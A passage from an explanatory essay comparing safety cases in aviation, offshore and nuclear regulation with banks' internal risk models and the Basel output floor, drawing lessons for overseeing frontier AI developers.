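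The ministry's team and the independent adviser, a defence technology company called QinetiQ, should both have caught this. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision, and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports, and sent a poorly briefed person to the crucial handover meeting.

Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Reorganisation and a target to cut costs by 20% in five years also distracted the ministry. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a related pipe burst on another Nimrod, but those involved still did not reconsider whether the aircraft was safe.

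The method put the fatal hazard on the list, but everything that depended on people following it up failed. A fixed requirement for fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a very hot pipe would have applied regardless of how anyone rated H73, although an inspector would still have had to check the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable in his 2017 speech. He recommended that the regulator and the armed forces, rather than the manufacturer, write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues.

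The problems also arose outside the military. Haddon-Cave points out that Cullen heard similar complaints when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

### Fixed requirements in nuclear power

Britain's nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, longer than any other industry. Nuclear regulators also use numerical estimates of risk, but they combine them with *deterministic* requirements. Under these, the designer must assume that a failure has happened and show that the plant can withstand it, however unlikely the designer thinks it is.

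American regulators adopted a set of these requirements in 1971. One requires the emergency system that cools a reactor's core after a leak to work even if the plant has lost power from the grid and any single component of the system has failed. A plant with one pump therefore needs a backup, no matter how unlikely its operator calculates a pump failure to be.

The requirement is this rigid because risk estimates can be badly wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose a pump fails on one occasion in 100. If two pumps fail independently, both will fail on one occasion in 10,000. But if 5% of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or the same maintenance error, they will fail together about six times as often. The estimate depends heavily on that 5%, which engineers may know only roughly, while the requirement for a second pump applies whatever the figure is.

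In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace how each might develop as equipment and people succeed or fail, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that damage the reactor core. This can reveal dangers that the rules don't cover. The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening.

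The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out how to combine risk estimates with fixed requirements in guidance first issued in 1998. An operator that wants to test a pump less often, for example, calculates how much the change would raise the yearly probability of core damage. The NRC regards an increase below one in a million as very small, and normally won't consider a change that adds more than one in 100,000. Even if the increase is very small, the operator must preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and comply with the regulations unless it obtains an exemption.

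Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a similar mixture. Under its principles, inspectors should expect both kinds of analysis in a safety case, and no single random failure should stop a safety system from doing its job. Designers can generally leave internal faults out of the strictest analysis if they expect them less than about once in 100,000 years. The British version is less binding than the American one because the principles are guidance for inspectors and not law, so an operator can argue that another design reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

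Evidence can still change a fixed requirement. In 2003, the NRC stopped requiring plants to have certain equipment for removing hydrogen after an accident, because research had shown that it did little to reduce the risk. It did this by rewriting the regulation for everyone, after public consultation. Getting a regulation rewritten is much harder for one company than producing a favourable estimate in its own safety case.

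Backups can also fail together. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the plant's emergency generators and electrical equipment, which were not protected against a wave of that height. A fixed requirement protects only against the failures its writers thought of, so regulators still need risk assessments to look for others.

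### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an influential critique of safety cases in 2011. She argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest and competent people too, and Greenblatt later raised the same worry about AI. Leveson's remedy is to have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm instead.

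The Nimrod safety case is a near-perfect example. Haddon-Cave reached much the same conclusion about military safety cases generally and called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". He was also wary of large tree diagrams, in which every element is there to support the claim at the top.

Leveson also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede this but reply that such evidence is hard to produce when accidents are rare, and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. The offshore figures support the first point, but evidence would be just as hard to produce if safety cases didn't work. Practitioners' opinions count for something, though many practitioners have a financial interest in safety cases because they write them for a living.

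Defenders have a better answer to the charge of bias, which is to have someone else look for the flaws. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, warned that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is often missing. He and his colleague John McDermid also thought that the writer of a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe. They wanted the writer to identify where more work is needed as well, which makes the remaining problems harder to ignore.

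Independent review can work. HSE's assessors raised hundreds of serious issues in two years, and operators changed their platforms as a result. The assessors were specialists whose job was to find problems, and a platform could not legally operate without HSE's acceptance. QinetiQ was also independent, but it was advising a customer that wanted the task finished, and it did not read the reports. An AI regulator that requires only an "independent reviewer" could get either kind of review.

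Outside review also comes late, after the safety case's writers have chosen which tests to run and which results to discuss, so a reviewer may never learn that a test was missing. Deliberately searching for counter-evidence during design addresses this problem better, and Leveson and the York engineers roughly agree on that. They disagree mainly about whether a document that must conclude a system is "safe enough" helps or hinders.

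I'd-rather-not-know is a powerful motive when a finding could delay a product, and neither side has a complete cure for it.

### What frontier AI lacks

Offshore operators can estimate how often a valve, pipe or other part will leak, because HSE has data on leaks since 1992 and on how many of each part are in use. There is no comparable record of how often AI models help to cause catastrophes. Developers have a great deal of data on everyday misuse, but it is of little use for estimating the risk of rare attacks by skilled people. A long run without disaster made people less careful with the Nimrod, and the same could happen with AI.

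An offshore platform also stays much the same for decades, so its operator can spend years on the safety case and then update it when something changes. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities that make the old argument irrelevant. They may also give an existing model new tools after its safety case has been reviewed.

Nuclear engineers know a lot about how pumps fail, so they can put a backup pump in another room, give it a separate power supply and buy it from a different manufacturer. It is harder to know whether two AI safeguards are independent. A filter and a monitor built from similar models may both miss the same cleverly worded request, and physically separating them would not prevent that.

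HSE also has inspectors who specialize in wells, corrosion, fire, pipelines and other fields, and who can tell when an operator's figures look wrong. In 2021, it carried out 114 inspections at 112 offshore installations and assessed 57 safety cases. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that neither AI developers nor governments yet had the processes or capacity to review safety cases effectively.

Experienced inspectors still find many problems on offshore platforms whose safety cases HSE has accepted. In 2024, they rated 30% of the areas they inspected as poor or worse, most commonly because of maintenance (Moore, 2025, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*). They found these problems by visiting the platforms. An AI regulator cannot carry out comparable inspections without access to the developer's models, staff and records.

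## How banks' own risk models understated risk

Banks know a lot about how loans fail because some borrowers default every year. From 2007, regulators let large banks use that knowledge to help set their own capital requirements. Researchers have since compared the banks' estimates with one another and with actual outcomes.

A bank's *capital* is the money its owners have at stake, mainly shares and retained profits. When borrowers fail to repay, the owners bear the losses first. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so a bank with little capital leaves much of its risk with the public. Regulators therefore require banks to have a minimum amount of capital.

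### Why regulators allowed internal models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards for the minimum capital banks must hold. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted a bank's assets into broad classes and gave each class a risk weight between 0 and 100%. Ordinary corporate loans all had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for a loan to a struggling one. The struggling firm paid more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer lending to it.

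Under the second agreement, which took effect in 2007, the regulator still wrote the risk weights for banks using the *standardised approach*. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could instead use an *internal model*, its own method of estimating risk. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) explains that a sophisticated bank may be able to measure risk more precisely than a simple rule can. Safe loans would then need less capital and risky loans more. Banks would also have a reason to build better systems for measuring and controlling risk.

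Good models are expensive to build, so the committee deliberately set the formula to require slightly less capital, on average, from banks that used them.

### From an estimate to a capital requirement

The internal-model approach uses three main estimates for each loan. The *probability of default* is the chance the borrower will fail to pay within the next year. The *loss given default* is the share of the debt the bank would lose if that happened, and the *exposure at default* is the amount the borrower would then owe. Under the simpler version, banks estimate only the probability of default for corporate loans, and the regulator supplies the other two figures. Under the advanced version, banks estimate all three.

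The Basel formula turns the probability of default, the loss given default and the length of the loan into a risk weight. Multiplying the exposure by the risk weight gives the loan's *risk-weighted assets*. The bank adds these up across its whole business, and its basic capital requirement is 8% of the total.

Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million without collateral. The risk weights below come from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) and use the regulator's standard values for everything except the probability of default.

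| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 76% | €7.6 million | €608,000 |
| 0.38% | 65% | €6.5 million | €520,000 |

The lower estimate frees €88,000 of capital, although the borrower has not changed. The bank could pay that money to its shareholders or use it to support about €1.7 million of further lending at the same risk weight.

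Nobody can tell from one loan which estimate was right, because the company will almost certainly survive the year either way. A supervisor can only find the error by comparing estimates with defaults across many loans.

### German banks after 2007

Behn and colleagues made that comparison using the German central bank's records of corporate loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted internal models, but those 45 made about half of the loans.

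German supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over a period of up to five years. During the changeover, a bank reported risk estimates for all these loans, but the estimates set its capital requirement for only some of them. The table compares the two groups of loans at the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| Average | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate set capital |
|---|---|---|
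| Reported probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight under the internal-model formula | 59% | 49% |
| Initial loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks' estimates of default rates were slightly too high when they had no effect on capital requirements, but too low when they determined those requirements. In the second case, borrowers defaulted nearly one and a half times as often as the banks had predicted. The 2015 version of the paper put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

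The initial losses were almost the same in both groups, but banks often take years to recognise the full loss on a bad loan. After the banks' later corrections, loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the portfolios with approved models, even though these loans had lower risk weights.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of the banks at once, where one bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's did not. Loan contracts usually put a firm into default on all its debts if it defaults on one, so both banks should have been estimating the same probability of default. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital.

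The Basel formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in an already low estimate of default risk greatly reduces the capital a bank needs. These low estimates were also the least accurate. The next table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups and shows how much capital a bank would need for each €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital using the estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
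|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest errors would produce only some of this pattern. The lowest estimates always include some that are too low by accident, but honest errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and those were too low as well.

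If the banks had calculated capital from actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. This is a rough estimate from a period that included a recession, and a longer period might give a smaller figure.

The banks don't seem to have cut their estimates for existing borrowers as soon as a supervisor approved a model. Such a cut would have been easy to notice. The errors were largest for new loans. In 2010, estimates fell short by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Banks could not change an approved model without permission, but their staff still supplied some of the inputs, such as judgements about a firm's management. Behn and colleagues suspect that banks had less reason to record unfavourable judgements once doing so raised their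 capital requirements.

The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, particularly to firms with low estimated probabilities of default. The reform was supposed to encourage lending to safe firms, but the banks' estimates were least reliable for firms that appeared safe.

### What the banks charged

A bank normally charges less interest on a loan it believes is safer. The German banks charged more on the loans for which they reported lower probabilities of default, even among loans to the same firm in the same year. The interest rates seem to have reflected a risk that was missing from the estimates the banks sent to the supervisor.

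Supervisors could not make this check because banks did not have to report the interest rate on each loan. Behn and colleagues worked out the rates from repayment patterns and firms' accounts, and could do this for about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 observations.

Interest rates also depend on other things. A bank can charge more if the borrower cannot borrow elsewhere. It may also want more interest on loans that are likely to default together in a recession, even if their average default rate is no higher. Behn and colleagues doubt that the second explanation matters much, because the loans under approved models defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery.

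The interest rates are good evidence that the banks had information about the extra risk, but weaker evidence that anyone deliberately reported a false figure. The loan officer who set the price and the analyst who ran the regulatory model may never have shared information. Behn and colleagues think banks used the discretion the rules gave them to reduce their capital requirements, but do not accuse them of fraud.

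### Banks short of capital

A bank close to its minimum capital requirement gains the most from a lower risk estimate. If banks understate risk to save capital, weakly capitalised banks should do it more. This was the pattern in Germany, where banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm in the same year. The estimates from the banks with the most capital were too high.

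Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, so they could compare different banks' assessments of the same loan at the same time. Their data covered 15 very large banks and nearly 15,000 loans from 2010 to 2013. On average, one bank's risk estimates were 25% below the middle estimate for the same loan, while another's were 69% above it.

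Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted assets reported lower probabilities of default. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as 1 percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by about a third. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos followed the same bank over time, which suggests that it doesn't only reflect some banks being more relaxed about risk and therefore holding less capital. It was also stronger for loans to privately held companies, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against.

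Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so they cannot show that the low estimates were wrong. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their models did not yet determine their capital requirements.

The understatement was largest for the safest loans in the German results and for the riskiest loans in the American results. Both teams say their result fits the incentive to save capital. Behn and colleagues point out that a small cut in estimated risk saves more capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos point out that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Because the incentive can explain opposite results, neither result is strong evidence for it. Part of the difference probably comes from measurement, since the American gaps are in percentage points, which tend to be larger for riskier loans. The finding about weakly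 capitalised banks is more convincing because both teams made the same prediction and it held in both countries.

The same is true of trading. Banks estimate the risk of their trading portfolios using *value-at-risk*. At the 99% level, this is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 days a quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should not exceed that figure any more often.

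Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days when large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada had trading losses above their own value-at-risk estimates between 2002 and 2013. Banks averaged 0.09 such days a quarter in the calm years up to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The average over all 497 quarterly observations was 0.54, which looks fine only because it combines calm and crisis years. A typical fall in a bank's capital (one standard deviation) led to 1.17 more of these days in the following quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress and regulators most needed reliable estimates.

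Regulators had a penalty for understating risk. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times its value-at-risk, and the multiple rose towards four if losses exceeded value-at-risk on five or more days in a year. But the penalty came later, so a bank that was short of capital could understate its risk to save money immediately and hope to raise more capital on better terms before the multiple rose.

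Banks that had just crossed the five-day threshold had almost five times as many bad days in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that the banks above the threshold were already facing extra scrutiny and had less to lose. Banks with poor models are also more likely to cross the threshold, though it would be odd if model quality dropped sharply at exactly that point.

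*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) covers 115 banks in 21 countries, using data from 2004 to 2010 according to VoxEU's *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*. After supervisors approved a bank's internal models, its risk-weighted assets fell relative to its total assets, most of all at weakly capitalised banks and where supervision was weak. Mariathasan and Merrouche accounted for the mix of assets but could not compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower, so their study is weaker evidence on its own. Its main value is in showing that the pattern was not confined to Germany and the United States.

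### Different answers for the same loans

In 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 international banking groups assessed the same hypothetical portfolio of lending to governments, banks and companies. As Arnal and Lannoo report, the committee worked out how each group's estimates would affect a bank with a capital ratio of 10%. For 22 of the 32, the ratio stayed within 1 percentage point of 10%. The most extreme groups' estimates moved it by as much as 2 points in either direction.

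A difference of two percentage points in either direction is large for a capital ratio. Suppose that two banks have identical loans and €10 billion of capital each. If one bank's model produces risk-weighted assets of about €83 billion and the other's produces €125 billion, the banks will report ratios of 12% and 8%. Investors would think the first bank much safer, even though the banks differ only in their models.

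A later Basel Committee study found that banks' average risk weights for home mortgages ranged from 5% to 80%. Under the basic 8% capital requirement, the bank with the lowest average would hold €0.40 of capital for every €100 of mortgages, and the bank with the highest would hold €6.40. In this study, however, each bank assessed its own mortgages, and some banks' mortgages were safer than others'. The hypothetical portfolio is therefore better evidence that the models were inconsistent, even though its results look less dramatic. It can't show which banks were right, and the banks with the highest estimates may have been too cautious.

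Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank tried to fix the models directly by reviewing internal models at the banks it supervised, including through more than 200 on-site examinations. The review produced over 5,000 findings and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the models it covered. At the basic 8% requirement, that increase corresponds to about €22 billion of capital.

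The size of the correction suggests that supervisors missed a lot when they first approved the models. It does not show how much of the understatement was deliberate, since examiners can find bad data or poor methods at a bank that was trying to measure its risk accurately. Large differences between banks remained after the review, according to Arnal and Lannoo.

### Innocent explanations

Real differences between portfolios could explain much of the spread in mortgage risk weights, and some of the fall that Mariathasan and Merrouche found. Those differences cannot explain why banks gave different estimates for the same firm or the same hypothetical loan, though banks can disagree honestly about these too. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues attribute differences between lenders to their credit models and private information as well as their incentives. But honest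 disagreement should not consistently produce lower risk estimates at banks that are short of capital.

Short data histories are a more plausible explanation. A model built on a few good years will underestimate defaults in a recession, and this probably explains part of the jump in trading losses during the financial crisis. It explains the German results less well. Banks generally started with the portfolios for which they had the most data, and supervisors held back the less developed models. If short histories were the cause, the models with shorter histories should have done worse, but their estimates were closer to the actual default rate. The estimates that set capital also remained too low after the economy recovered.

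A bank can also end up with overrated borrowers through bad luck. When several banks compete for a firm, the one with the most optimistic model may win the business. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it would not explain the interest rates, because a bank that overrated a firm should have charged it a lower rate.

Supervisors also accept different methods, and the Basel Committee thought that this contributed to the variation between banks. Differences between supervisors can't explain the variation within Germany, however. Even where supervisors differ, a bank can take advantage of a lenient one. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a recent review of the research, concludes that banks have less discretion when they are more distant from their supervisors.

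German supervisors could have missed the problem without being lenient. They had to check hundreds of models one at a time, and defaults among safe borrowers are rare. Suppose a model covers 200 firms and gives each a 0.06% chance of default, but the true chance is 0.53%, the average for the safest group of German loans. If defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none in a year is 0.9947²⁰⁰, or about 35%. A supervisor would often see nothing wrong with an estimate that was about a ninth of the true figure. Behn and colleagues could see the error because they had data on all the banks at once.

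They doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by building the models themselves, because banks would still adapt their behaviour to whatever those models measured. But supervisors would have less reason than banks to want a low estimate of risk.

Although the approved German models' estimates were too low overall, they were better than the unapproved models at distinguishing firms that would default from those that would not. Banks could therefore keep using them to compare borrowers while regulators limited how far the models could reduce total capital. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on such a limit, a floor of 72.5% of the standardised figure.

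## The Basel output floor

The output floor is the best-known example of a fixed backstop beneath companies' own estimates of risk. The Basel Committee agreed on it in December 2017, after studies had found differences between banks' risk-weighted assets that their portfolios could not explain. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledged that banks had an incentive to minimise risk weights when their models set their capital requirements, and that nobody could reliably model some assets, such as loans to borrowers that rarely default. The committee still allowed internal models but limited how much they could lower a bank's capital requirements.

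### The formula

A bank with approved internal models has to work out its risk-weighted assets twice. Its *own figure* uses internal models where its supervisor allows them and the regulator's methods for everything else. The *standardised figure* uses only the regulator's methods. The bank's capital requirement then depends on the larger of two numbers:

final risk-weighted assets = max(own figure, 0.725 × standardised figure).

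The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* includes a worked example. Its figures have no currency, but they could be billions of euros.

| | Bank's own figure | Standardised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 |
| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 |
| Loans, class C (no internal model) | 12 | 12 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (no internal model) | 12 | 12 |
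| Total | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. The bank has to use this figure because it is higher than 76. At the basic 8% requirement, it needs €8.12 billion of capital instead of €6.08 billion, an increase of about a third. Without internal models, it would need €11.2 billion.

The bank can keep using its models and still benefits from them. Before the floor was applied, the models cut its risk-weighted assets by 46% compared with the standardised figure. With the floor, the reduction is 27.5%, the most the rule allows. If the models had produced a total of 110, the floor would have made no difference. Supervisors still have to approve and check the models, because the bank's own figure determines its capital requirement whenever that figure is above the floor.

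The 2017 reforms restricted the models in other ways. Banks can no longer use them for shares or for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, fines and failed systems. For loans to large companies and other banks, they can no longer estimate the loss given default themselves. The reforms also set a minimum for the probability of default, however safe a borrower looks.

### One floor for the whole bank

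The committee applied the floor to a bank's total risk-weighted assets because it wanted capital ratios to be comparable between banks, and those ratios depend on the total. A bank can therefore use a very low estimate for one group of loans as long as its other figures are high enough to keep the total at or above the floor.

A separate floor on each line of the example would be stricter, raising the total from 101.5 to 108.1. Class A would rise from 45 to 58, class B from 5 to 23.2 and market risk from 2 to 2.9, while the two lines without models would stay at 12 each. A single floor gives a lower total because the bank already uses 100% of the standardised figure for the two lines it doesn't model, which allows lower estimates on the lines it does model.

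This flexibility is useful if class B is as safe as the bank thinks, but it also means the floor can miss large errors. Suppose a bank lent equal amounts, unsecured, to each of the four groups of German borrowers in the study by Behn and colleagues, and every loan had a standardised weight of 100%. For each €100 of lending, the bank's models would require about €6.50 of capital and the floor would require €5.80. The floor would have no effect, even though the actual default rates implied the bank needed €9.40.

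The floor would have a much larger effect at a bank that lent only to the two groups that looked safest. Under its own models, the bank would need €2.90 of capital for each €100 lent. The floor would double that to €5.80, still below the €6.95 implied by the actual default rates. A floor on the total therefore works best against a bank whose loans mostly look very safe.

The European Union applies the floor to individual banks within a group as well as to the group, which makes it harder for one subsidiary's high figures to offset another's low ones. Governments can exempt subsidiaries from meeting the floor individually if the parent is in the same country and the group meets the floor.

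### Negotiating the number

Basel already had a floor, but countries interpreted it differently, and it was based on the 1988 risk weights, which many banks no longer calculated. The committee considered levels between 60% and 90% in a 2016 consultation on a replacement. Disagreement over the level delayed the whole package by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*.

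According to Deloitte's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, the main division was between American and European regulators, who disagreed about how far to trust internal models. American law already limited what large banks could gain from using these models, so a high floor would affect American banks less.

The 72.5% figure was a compromise between these governments, not an estimate of how far banks understate risk. That doesn't make it a bad number, since a much lower floor would rarely bind and a floor of 100% would leave no capital benefit from internal models. But it gives the floor's defenders little basis for rejecting a proposal to lower it to 70% or 65%.

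### The phase-in and the exemptions

The committee planned to introduce the floor in steps from 2022. It postponed the start by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the EU added another two years.

| Floor, as a share of the standardised figure | Original Basel date | Revised Basel date | EU date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| 55% | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| 60% | 2024 | 2025 | 2027 |
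| 65% | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
| 70% | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 72.5% | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |

The early steps have little effect. At the EU's 2026 level of 55%, the example bank's floor is 77, barely above the bank's own figure of 76. During the phase-in, the Basel Committee also lets supervisors limit the increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets to 25%. This limit would hold the example bank at 95 instead of 98 when the floor reached 70%.

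The EU also has temporary exemptions, which Arnal and Lannoo describe as a second layer of transition. Most European companies have no credit rating from an outside agency, and a loan to an unrated company normally has a standardised weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank can use 65% when calculating the floor if it estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%. Governments can also allow lower weights for some mortgages, and there are temporary rules for derivatives and securitisations. The EU could extend these measures by up to four years, to the end of 2036.

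The exemption for unrated companies brings back the problem the floor was supposed to solve. Suppose the company in the earlier €10 million loan example is unrated and the floor binds at 72.5%. The bank could estimate the company's probability of default at either 0.54% or 0.38%. With the higher estimate, the loan adds €580,000 to the bank's required capital. With the lower estimate, the loan qualifies for the exemption and adds only €377,000. The lower estimate therefore reduces required capital by €203,000, more than twice the €88,000 reduction under the internal-model formula alone.

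The bank's own estimate therefore partly determines how high its backstop is. The bank still needs its supervisor's approval for the model, and the exemption can't reduce the weight below 65%. But a bank whose estimate is just above 0.5% has a strong reason to look for a lower one.

### Objections to the floor

Banks object that the floor penalises safe lending. A bank that specialises in very safe mortgages may calculate a low figure itself because its borrowers nearly always repay, but the floor makes it hold capital against a risk it doesn't have. The same applies to loans to sound European companies without credit ratings, because the standardised approach distinguishes them poorly from weaker ones.

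The objection is partly right, since any floor that catches understated estimates will also catch some accurate ones. But the German banks' estimates were least reliable for the borrowers that looked safest, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the lending is safe. The committee also revised the standardised approach in 2017 to distinguish more carefully between kinds of property loan, which should reduce the number of safe mortgages with high weights.

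Arnal and Lannoo add that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. This point is weaker than it sounds, because the EU floor has so far been only 50% or 55%. They also say that the European banking sector as a whole would need little extra capital to meet the full rules. However, some banks that rely heavily on internal models would need much more.

The floor can also push a bank towards riskier lending. Suppose the full floor binds, no exemption applies, and the bank can lend €10 million to either of two unrated companies. Its models give the safer company a risk weight of 30% and the riskier one 90%.

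| | Capital for the safer loan | Capital for the riskier loan |
|---|---|---|
| Under the bank's models alone | €240,000 | €720,000 |
| When the floor binds | €580,000 | €580,000 |

Once the floor binds, the riskier loan needs no more capital than the safer one and probably pays more interest. The 1988 rules had the same flaw, which internal models were meant to fix.

A bank can add only so much risk without needing more capital. Each time it replaces a safer loan with a riskier one, its own figure rises while the floor stays the same. Once its own figure exceeds the floor, the bank's models determine the requirement again. The bank in the Basel example could raise its own figure from 76 to 101.5 before reaching that point. That would be a third more risk by its own estimate, and a supervisor should watch for it.

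Another objection is that a bank has less reason to build a good model if the model can't reduce its capital requirement any further. But banks have other reasons to measure risk well, such as deciding whom to lend to and what interest to charge. The capital saving was also a poor reward for good modelling, because a bank received it for a low estimate whether or not it was accurate.

The most serious problem is that the regulator's own weights may be wrong. The floor is a percentage of the standardised figure, so if a standardised weight is too low, the floor is too low for every bank. European rules gave euro-area government bonds a weight of zero, so a 72.5% output floor would not have made banks hold any capital against them. In 2012, private investors in Greek government bonds had to accept a loss of more than half of the bonds' face value.

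### The leverage ratio and Haldane's case for simple rules

Basel has a second backstop that doesn't use risk weights. Under the *leverage ratio*, a bank's Tier 1 capital, which consists mainly of shares and retained profits, must be at least 3% of its total exposures. A government bond counts as much as a loan of the same size to a struggling restaurant. The most important global banks need a higher ratio. For example, a bank whose importance requires it to hold extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets must have a leverage ratio of at least 4%.

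Which backstop requires more capital depends on what a bank owns. The minimum Tier 1 requirement is 6% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank at the full output floor needs Tier 1 capital of 0.725 × 6%, or 4.35%, of its standardised risk-weighted assets. Ignoring the additional buffers required of banks, the 3% leverage ratio requires more capital whenever the average standardised risk weight is below about 69%. The leverage ratio is therefore probably the tighter limit for a bank that owns mostly government bonds and safe mortgages, and the output floor for one that lends mostly to companies.

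A bank can't lower its leverage requirement by changing a risk estimate, and a regulator can't accidentally lower it by setting a risk weight too low. But the leverage ratio gives banks an even stronger reason to choose risky assets than the output floor does, because it treats all loans the same, while the output floor requires more capital for the kinds of loan that the regulator considers risky.

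Andrew Haldane, then head of financial stability at the Bank of England, made a well-known case for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle at which it looks up at the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane thought bank regulators had been relying on complex calculations instead of simple rules like this one. The Basel agreements had grown from 30 pages in the first to 616 in the third.

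His main argument was that simple rules can do better than complicated models under uncertainty. A large bank's models may need thousands of estimates, and the data behind them cover few financial crises. A complicated model can fit that data closely and still predict the next crisis badly, because it has learned details that will not recur. A simple rule ignores those details. Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 large banks and found that leverage ratios from before the 2008 crisis distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived better than risk-weighted ratios did. They wanted regulators to give the leverage ratio more weight and suggested that broad, standardised measures of risk could replace internal models.

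This is good evidence that the risk-weighted ratios of the time were poor, but weaker evidence about how a leverage ratio would work as the main rule. Many of these banks, particularly in Europe, did not have to meet a leverage requirement before the crisis, so they had no reason to arrange their business around one. If regulators had relied on a leverage ratio, more banks would have moved into risky assets, and the ratio would probably have become a worse guide to which banks were safe.

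The output floor only partly addresses Haldane's criticism. It limits the damage a bad model can do, but it adds a second full calculation to rules he already considered too complicated. The committee kept the leverage ratio alongside it, and each covers some risks the other misses. The leverage ratio requires capital even for government bonds with a risk weight of zero, while the risk-weighted rules require more capital from a bank that holds mostly the riskiest loans.

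### The American proposal

In March 2026, American regulators proposed new capital rules without a general output floor. The proposal would also stop the largest banks from using internal models to set their capital for credit and operational risk. These banks would have to use the regulator's methods instead, so there would be little need for a floor under those models. The Basel rules permit this because they allow internal models but don't require them.

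European banks worry about competing with American banks under different rules. Wilkes (2026) writes in *Europe's next chore* that the United States rejected the floor and left the EU with difficult choices. Arnal and Lannoo reply that the American decision is not a precedent for weakening the European floor, because European banks would keep their internal models. Their argument is convincing for ordinary loans, where the American proposal relies less on banks' own estimates than the European rules do.

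It is less convincing for trading, where American banks would keep their internal models. In some cases, a bank could use the standardised figure if it was lower than its model's figure and its supervisor approved. The standardised figure would then cap the bank's capital requirement instead of setting a minimum. A European bank with a large trading business could reasonably complain about this, but the complaint supports changing the trading rules, not lowering the floor for mortgages and company loans. The EU has already postponed parts of its new trading rules and adopted a measure in June 2026 to soften their effects until the end of 2029.

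### Pressure on the European floor

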